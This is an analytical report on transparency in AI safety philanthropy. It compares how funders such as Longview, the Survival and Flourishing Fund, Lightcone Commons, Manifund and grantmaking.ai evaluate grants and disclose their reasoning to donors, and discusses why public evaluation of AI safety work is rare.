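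Townsend (2023) reported in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that Longview gave him some private information on all of the fund's grants. For several of them he saw nearly the whole case for the grant, but for the rest he saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some points staff had considered. He also saw some or all of the reasoning on six other Longview grants or investigations, a list of its advisers, and its internal guide to grantmaking. He saw only one potential grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded.

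Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in the evaluation. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it and written its public reports, and both organisations belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. To reduce the conflict, it stopped working on the fund's communications partway through the evaluation.

Townsend judged Longview favorably. He looked for flaws in the case for one technical grant and found none, though he had to take most of its premises on trust from Longview and its advisers. For an older grant to a group he knew, he checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found that the group had done at least as well as the forecasts implied. He also found inconsistencies. For example, forecasts were optional, and Longview checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant.

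In almost every case where Townsend could read the fund's internal reasoning, staff had considered the downsides or the case against the grant. The public reports left this out, so donors saw only the arguments in favour. He put much of the blame on Giving What We Can, which had written the reports.

The Long-Term Future Fund published less overall, but Townsend thought that what it did publish was more even-handed. Giving What We Can liked the fund's applicants and its basic process for choosing among them, but wanted it to answer applicants faster and to record more and better reasoning for its grants. Even an outsider with complete access to the fund's files would therefore not have found a full explanation of some grants.

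Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer one fund to the other, recommended both, and planned to split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It told readers they would still have to trust its judgement to a significant extent, since it couldn't share details of individual grants.

A forum user later complained that the two recommendations rested partly on not knowing of a clearly better option, while Giving What We Can had declined to fully recommend a global health fund because of errors in its calculations. The reports' author replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good by their own judgment, which might mean giving to a less thoroughly vetted fund. That aim is reasonable, but a donor who sees both kinds of fund on one list of recommendations could easily assume they had met the same standard.

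The planned re-evaluation has not appeared. Giving What We Can (2025) examined only two global health evaluators that year and named the two catastrophic-risk funds among its next priorities. Both funds then announced that they were closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators and found only one ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, with results due by December. It plans a larger round in early 2027 that will include the Transformative AI Fund. It won't apply its 2023 verdict to that fund, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different.

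As of October 2026, Giving What We Can has no recommended AI safety fund that donors can still rely on. If the 2027 round doesn't produce one, its researchers expect to choose grants themselves, after consulting experts.

### Why evaluation is difficult

People have offered many reasons why no permanent public evaluator exists, some of which concern how hard it is to judge the work at all.

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a project prevented. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, replied in Eevee's discussion that people can measure a project's earlier steps, such as how well his team finds known viruses in genetic sequencing data. Another user, CEvans, answered that turning that measurement into an estimate of reduced risk takes several more guesses, such as how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus.

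Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated the value of a hypothetical project to get a law on advanced AI passed. He gave it a 4% chance of success and guessed that the law would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying the two gives an expected reduction of 0.0004, or 400 micro-dooms. He estimated about 1.6 micro-dooms for a year's work by an average trainee researcher.

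Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought that ten hours' work on each would narrow the uncertainty a lot. He also pointed out that the industry might capture the regulator the law created, making the law's effect minus five points instead of plus one. On that assumption, the project would add 2,000 micro-dooms of risk. CEvans feared that such figures would mislead donors who didn't know how much the estimates depended on guesses.

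Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in Trazzi's discussion that an evaluator could state a worldview and then estimate what a million dollars would achieve if that worldview were true. Eevee proposed judging the quality of a group's research and workplace, and leaving donors to decide which problems mattered. But another user, Jason, doubted that many subfields agree on what good research is.

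AI safety also changes quickly. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, noted that a line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. As she understood it, one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. An evaluation of an AI safety group might be out of date in far less time.

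These are good reasons not to expect a figure like GiveWell's 16 times a benchmark. They don't explain the lack of public evaluations, because funders face the same uncertainty and still make hundreds of grants a year. Evaluators could publish the sort of opinion that funders already act on, date it, and say how uncertain they are.

### Why few evaluations become public

The other reasons are about who would write evaluations, who would read them, and what would happen to the writer.

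Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested Sempere's follow-up, thought that most people able to evaluate these organisations preferred to work at Open Philanthropy or to do the research themselves. When a funder hires such a person, they can still evaluate organisations, but the funder decides whether anyone else can read the results. Gooen also hadn't seen large funders show much interest in paying for outside evaluation. Joel Becker, who had taken early steps towards setting up an evaluator, said that funders' lack of interest had so far blocked him. But Larsen said he would love to fund an evaluator if he expected the work to be done well.

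Gooen and Zabel both mentioned that few ordinary donors would use such evaluations. The lack of evaluations may be partly why there are so few, since one commenter gave the lack of an evaluator as a reason for not having moved any donations to longtermist causes. The shortage of donors is also a much weaker explanation now that there are new donors from AI companies.

In 2023, Jason made a related argument that the best fifth or so of longtermist organisations would probably get funded anyway, so a good review would not bring them much extra money. If billions of dollars now arrive, this may be even more true of well-known groups, and an evaluator would be most useful for small and new ones, though they also have the least record to examine.

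Chen thought AI safety was a tight-knit field where opinions spread by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of people one knew took "some thick skin". He added that Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish their own analyses. Gooen also saw a shortage of candid evaluation in a field where most people were friendly with one another. An outside evaluator would have the same trouble unless it hired people from outside the field, who would know less about the work.

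### New attempts in 2026

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have launched a full equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety, but there have been partial attempts. Chen and Marcus Abramovitch published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers. Output in this part of the field is unusually easy to count because anyone can look up views, as Sempere had done for Miles. In April 2026, Chen said that Manifund had no other evaluations on the way.

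Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator and grantmaker, publishes short justifications for its AI grants. For a $500,000 grant to a team at FAR.AI, it reported that the team's tests had led Google to make its Gemini model much less likely to manipulate users, and said the new money would pay for tests for the EU's AI Office. Open Philanthropy made a grant more than fifty times as large to the same organisation, but its three-sentence description gives less of a reason for the grant.

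In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch tried using AI to do the research. Its system forecast whether outsiders would act on the work of 18 groups with open funding proposals by the end of 2028, with and without a donation. The system ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and contacted none of the applicants. The largest effect reported in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* was for ControlAI, a campaign group. The system gave a 39% chance that 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US would sign ControlAI's statements if the donor gave nothing, and 70% if the donor gave $1 million.

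The ranking depends heavily on how the results are compared. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, gained only 10 percentage points, but it asked for $50,000, which works out to about 20 points per $100,000, compared with three for ControlAI. The outcomes also differ in kind, and a signature may be worth much less than a research method that other groups adopt. The author, who works at FutureSearch, warned that the forecasts were not verdicts on the applicants and that the system could neglect warning signs that barely affected the forecast. The system is cheap enough to run every month, but it can use only the same public information that Nottingham had.

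The most ambitious new project is grantmaking.ai, which Brooks (2026) announced in April in *We're building grantmaking.ai*. It is meant to be a public database of organisations, researchers and projects that need money, where experienced reviewers publish and explain their top picks. An unnamed AI safety donor is paying for the site and for a first round of $1 million, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks promised to publish every application, review and decision in that round, which is more than any large AI safety funder does. By the end of July the site had open proposals, and FutureSearch drew on them.

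Anyone can choose to stay out of the database, so donors may have the same trouble interpreting a missing name as they do with Zvi's guide. When a reader asked about the drawbacks, Brooks said he hadn't yet worked out what to do about negative comments. He thought they could help donors but might also harm people and projects, and he was considering showing them only to verified funders.

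## Ways to disclose part of an evaluation

A funder that won't publish its full evaluations can publish part of them or share them in full with fewer people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every figure but hardly any reasons. Longview and the new platform Lightcone Commons circulate written reasons mainly among large donors.

### Amounts without reasons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a round in which twelve "recommenders", its word for grant evaluators, advised Jaan Tallinn on his giving. Six worked in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. Nine of the twelve let the fund publish their names. The round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million, more than the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected.

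The fund lists nearly 90 recommendations and splits each total by track. MIRI, for example, got $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was a recommender in the Main Track, so readers can see that almost none of the money came from his own group of evaluators. They can't rule out other ties, because one of the three Freedom Track recommenders is anonymous.

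The fund also puts an asterisk beside any recommendation that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. Two recommendations were marked this way in 2025. Ovelle Bio ($667,000) has two asterisks, meaning that at least two people objected, and Zig Zag Technology ($30,000) has one. Donors don't learn who objected or why. The stated purpose of every grant on the list is some form of "general support".

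Grant amounts can reveal doubts that nobody wrote down. Applicants who can't wait for the end of a round may get a "speculation grant" first. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 this way, and the recommenders later settled on only $85,000. The institute was allowed to keep the larger sum, but the two figures show that the recommenders were less keen than whoever made the first grant. They may have doubted the work, or liked it but thought it needed less money. A sentence of explanation might have been kinder to the institute than the figures alone.

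Outsiders can add up the figures. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. Totals like these help a donor looking for neglected causes, but not one choosing between two AI groups. They also omit some giving, because the fund lists "most" of its final recommendations and may add others later, and Tallinn can make grants that the process didn't endorse.

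### How the S-process combines opinions

The "S" in "S-process" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

Each recommender reads applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually starts high and falls, because a group's first $50,000 tends to matter more than its tenth $50,000. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them can direct. Software then lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender gives the next sum to the group where their own curves show it would do the most good, counting what the others have already given.

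The recommenders see the simulated result, discuss it and revise their curves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says they vote on which topics to discuss and can keep revising until the last meeting ends. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

An invented example shows why the result is hard to explain. Suppose Tallinn trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, and lets each direct $100,000 in blocks of $50,000. The numbers show how much good each expects a block to do.

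| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, first $50,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Ana, second $50,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben, first $50,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Ben, second $50,000 | 0 | 8 |

If Ana were the only recommender, with the same $100,000, she would give one block to X and one to Y. But Ben pays for Y's first block, so Ana funds a second block for X (6) rather than a second block for Y (3). Ben then gives Y its second block, and each group ends up with $100,000.

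Ben thinks X is nearly worthless, yet X gets twice as much as Ana alone would have given it, because Ben funded Y. Ana could explain why she likes X, but that wouldn't explain the amount. Someone who sees only the two equal totals might also conclude that Ana and Ben rated the groups equally, though neither did.

The real process also uses a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated thirteenth evaluator that the fund added in 2025 and that averages everyone's curves. It accounts for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, so nearly three-quarters of that money was not any particular person's choice. Applicants could also ask for some of their funding as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too, and the software raised the evaluations of applicants who asked. FAR.AI took $719,000 in this form, at 25 cents for each outside dollar, and must raise almost $2.9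 million elsewhere to collect all of it.

The fund says its method favours groups that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the recommenders' average opinion. A single official reason for each grant would therefore be partly made up, but the fund could publish several reasons. Someone who helps run the process explained under the Lightcone Commons announcement that recommenders have to write some kind of note on each proposal they evaluate, and that the fund also asks them for feedback to applicants. The notes of two or three recommenders who disagreed about a group would probably be more useful to a donor than an agreed summary.

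Recommenders are already allowed to publish their own notes and curves if they protect the privacy of applicants and of colleagues who want to stay anonymous. Zvi draws on his work for the fund in his guides for donors, but such disclosure depends on one person's willingness to write.

Asking every recommender to do the same would be difficult. The process nominally takes each of them 30 hours. In the 2026 round they faced more than 200 applications, even after an initial filter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. That is about nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, still felt short of time, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load. Publishing rough notes would need little extra writing, but someone would have to check them for private details. A recommender who has spent nine minutes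 on a group also may not want the group to read the notes.

### Reasons that only funders can read

In the summer of 2026, Habryka announced a platform that opens the S-process to many funders at once (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, and had helped build the software for Tallinn's fund.

He hoped that funders would give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list had $10 million from Tallinn, if others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Two anonymous donors would together give at least $5 million. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing, planned to give about $2 million each, and two individuals would give the remaining $300,000. Lightcone Commons has since announced on its home page that the first round's grants are final, with a public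 report on what the round funded.

Funders on the platform split the cost of a grant in proportion to their budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one would give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. The first funder pays only $50,000, though it would have given $100,000, so even a complete list of payments wouldn't show how much each funder valued a project.

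Participating funders can see much more than the payments. They get all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can watch or read the evaluators' debates. Habryka advises funders who don't already trust a particular evaluator to spend about 10 hours on this material, and those who want to assess the applicants themselves to spend about 50. If he is right, sharing the evaluators' reasoning saves each funder about 40 hours, though he has an interest in making the platform look efficient.

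Evaluators decide who can read their explanations. By default, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's ranking of projects. For a written evaluation, the evaluator can choose one of four settings:

- only the evaluator
- selected people
- all funders and evaluators
- everyone on the platform except applicants

The widest of these settings excludes both applicants and the public. Applicants show their own case to every funder, evaluator and "direct grantor" (someone with a budget for quick grants) by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to see earlier comments about an organisation if the commenters shared them widely. If a mistaken evaluation puts several funders off, the applicant may never learn that it exists. GiveWell gave charities a chance to correct its drafts, but on this platform the privacy that protects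 applicants from public embarrassment also denies them a right to reply.

Unlike most grantmakers, evaluators have a financial reason to explain their advice. They receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so they share $400,000 on a $20 million round. Explanations are voluntary, but an evaluator who writes none will probably attract less money. The fee could also tempt evaluators to sound surer than they are, since it depends on how much money they attract and not on how well the grants turn out.

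Some evaluators, including Soares and Habryka, also lead organisations that need grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,311,000 for Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2025. Only funders on the platform can check the evaluations for signs of favouritism.

Joining as a funder requires a call with Habryka, who wants to know that new funders will treat applications as sensitive and are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in the round. This makes it harder for an opponent to join, although every additional funder is another person who could leak a document. The $50,000 expectation also keeps out smaller donors, such as an engineer with $20,000 to give. Some smaller donors have money in the first round anyway because they donated to the Long-Term Future Fund, but that doesn't entitle them to read the evaluations.

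Longview makes a similar division between donors. It runs three private funds for people who give more than $100,000, covering advanced AI, digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally) and nuclear weapons policy. Longview sends its reports on these funds directly to the donors. It says this lets it support projects that are confidential, ambitious or "higher-variance" (with a wider range of possible results).

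Confidentiality is a good reason to keep part of a report private. Ambition is a weaker reason, unless Longview fears that readers will ridicule the failures. Staff already write these reports, so lack of time to write can't be the main obstacle to a public version.

Readers who can't see a fund's reports have to guess what it supports. When Longview described its funds on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter endorsed the AI fund but not the digital sentience fund, which he expected to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused efforts to attract people to the field. He admitted he hadn't looked into it much. The fund's manager replied that he shared the commenter's main goal of making the long-term future go well and that the work the commenter favoured was probably near the top of his own list. The commenter was "somewhat glad" to hear it but still doubted that broad recruiting would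 help. They could have had a more useful argument about actual grants if both had been able to cite the fund's reports.

### Public reports on a few grants

Longview publishes an annual report on its Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could support until Longview decided to close it. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants, all of which the report describes. The policy grants paid for work on AI rules in the US and Europe, training for future officials, and talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and arms control. The research grants went to groups that test what AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone misuse biology.

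A small donor can learn from the public report what the money was for. The fund makes six grants a year, few enough for Longview to describe each one. But Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, and the report covers only roughly 3% of that. Giving What We Can found in 2023 that the fund's earlier public reports also gave donors only the arguments in favor of each grant.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, has promised to be "transparent by default". EA Funds will continue to list the fund's public grants in a database. The planned quarterly reports will include a few representative write-ups, break down all grants by cause and size, assess their impact, and show how quickly the fund answers applicants. The first report is due by the end of 2026, and EA Funds asked readers to judge the fund by these reports rather than by the launch announcement.

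The new fund's stated policy also makes it harder to keep a grant private. Applicants to the old fund could ask for no public report. The new fund will leave a grant out of its database when its staff and the grantee agree that the work shouldn't be public. It will still count the grant in its totals, so donors will be able to see how much of their money went to private grants, which the old fund's donors often had to ask about.

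Publishing totals that include private grants can reveal more than the fund intends. If the public database shows 19 grants worth $900,000 for a quarter and the report counts 20 worth $1 million, readers can work out that the private grant was for $100,000. The breakdown by cause may also show its field, which could identify the recipient if only a few researchers work in it. The fund could avoid this by reporting private grants once a year or by combining small categories.

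The other weak point is the word "representative", because the managers will pick the examples, and even honest managers may prefer grants that are easy to defend. A random selection, which a forum user once suggested to the old fund, would be fairer and take no more time. At four hours each, five write-ups a quarter would take 20 hours. That should be manageable, since the new fund has a full-time head and is hiring a full-time grantmaker. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and it started with about $1 million, so five write-ups could cover a good share of its early spending.

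### Public proposals and comments

On Manifund, applicants publish their own reasoning, so it is public from the start. The site lists proposals under their authors' names, each with a short description. They include Habryka's request for money for LessWrong, Nuño Sempere's plan for an emergency response team, and a project by five teenagers to interpret electrical signals from the brain. Apart Research, which complained that Open Philanthropy had reviewed it too superficially, also has a proposal there, so donors can read its case without relying on another funder's opinion.

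Naming the people who made a grant lets readers look at the other projects those people have supported and decide how far to trust them. Readers can do this for the $38,000 grant to ChinaTalk, which Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger made, but not for the $676,000 that a simulated recommender assigned to FAR.AI.

A regrantor who has read a public proposal can comment on it in minutes. But regrantors who pass over a proposal don't have to comment, so donors learn as little from a proposal with no funding or comments as from an unexplained refusal. People who need privacy, and policy groups that don't want to reveal their plans, will probably apply elsewhere or leave out the most important details.

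The new site grantmaking.ai takes a similar approach across the whole field and is meant to collect reasons as well as amounts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, both the site's chosen reviewers and the wider community can share evaluations there, and donors can use it to coordinate their funding.

Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources and browsable by funder or recipient. It should make it easier to see who supports a group, which otherwise requires searching several databases. But it can't include reasons that funders never published, and they have published few for most recent grants.

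Lightcone Commons has imported live applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so the public may be able to read a group's proposal on one site while funders privately discuss its weaknesses on another.

### The arrangements compared

Keeping criticism from the public helps a grantee less if every large funder can read it, so the table includes protection from other funders as well as from the public. The entries on staff time and exposure are rough judgements, and those for the Transformative AI Fund and grantmaking.ai depend on both keeping their promises.

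| Arrangement | Information for donors | Staff time | Protection of grantees | Exposure to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's list | Recipients, amounts by track, and whether a recommender objected; no reasons | Low, since the process produces the figures anyway | Good, though a low figure can hint at doubts | Names and sums, but no plans |
| Lightcone Commons | Nearly all evaluations for participating funders; a report on what the round funded for everyone else | Moderate; evaluators earn a fee | Good against the public, poor against other funders, with no right to reply | Low, unless someone leaks an evaluation or a court demands it |
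| Longview's private fund reports | Reports for large donors; nothing for others | Moderate | Good | Low, with the same exceptions |
| Longview's public annual report | A description of each grant, with few of the doubts | Low for six grants a year | Good | Names and general aims |
| Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports | A database, totals that include private grants, and reasons for a few examples | Moderate | Good, if the totals don't identify private grants | Names and sums, plus whatever the examples reveal |
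| Manifund's public proposals | The applicant's full case, and often the regrantor's reasons | Very low | Poor, since unfunded proposals stay online | High for any plans in a proposal |
| grantmaking.ai's public reviews | Applications, reviews and decisions | Moderate, shared among reviewers | Uncertain until the site decides how to handle criticism | High for any plans in an application |
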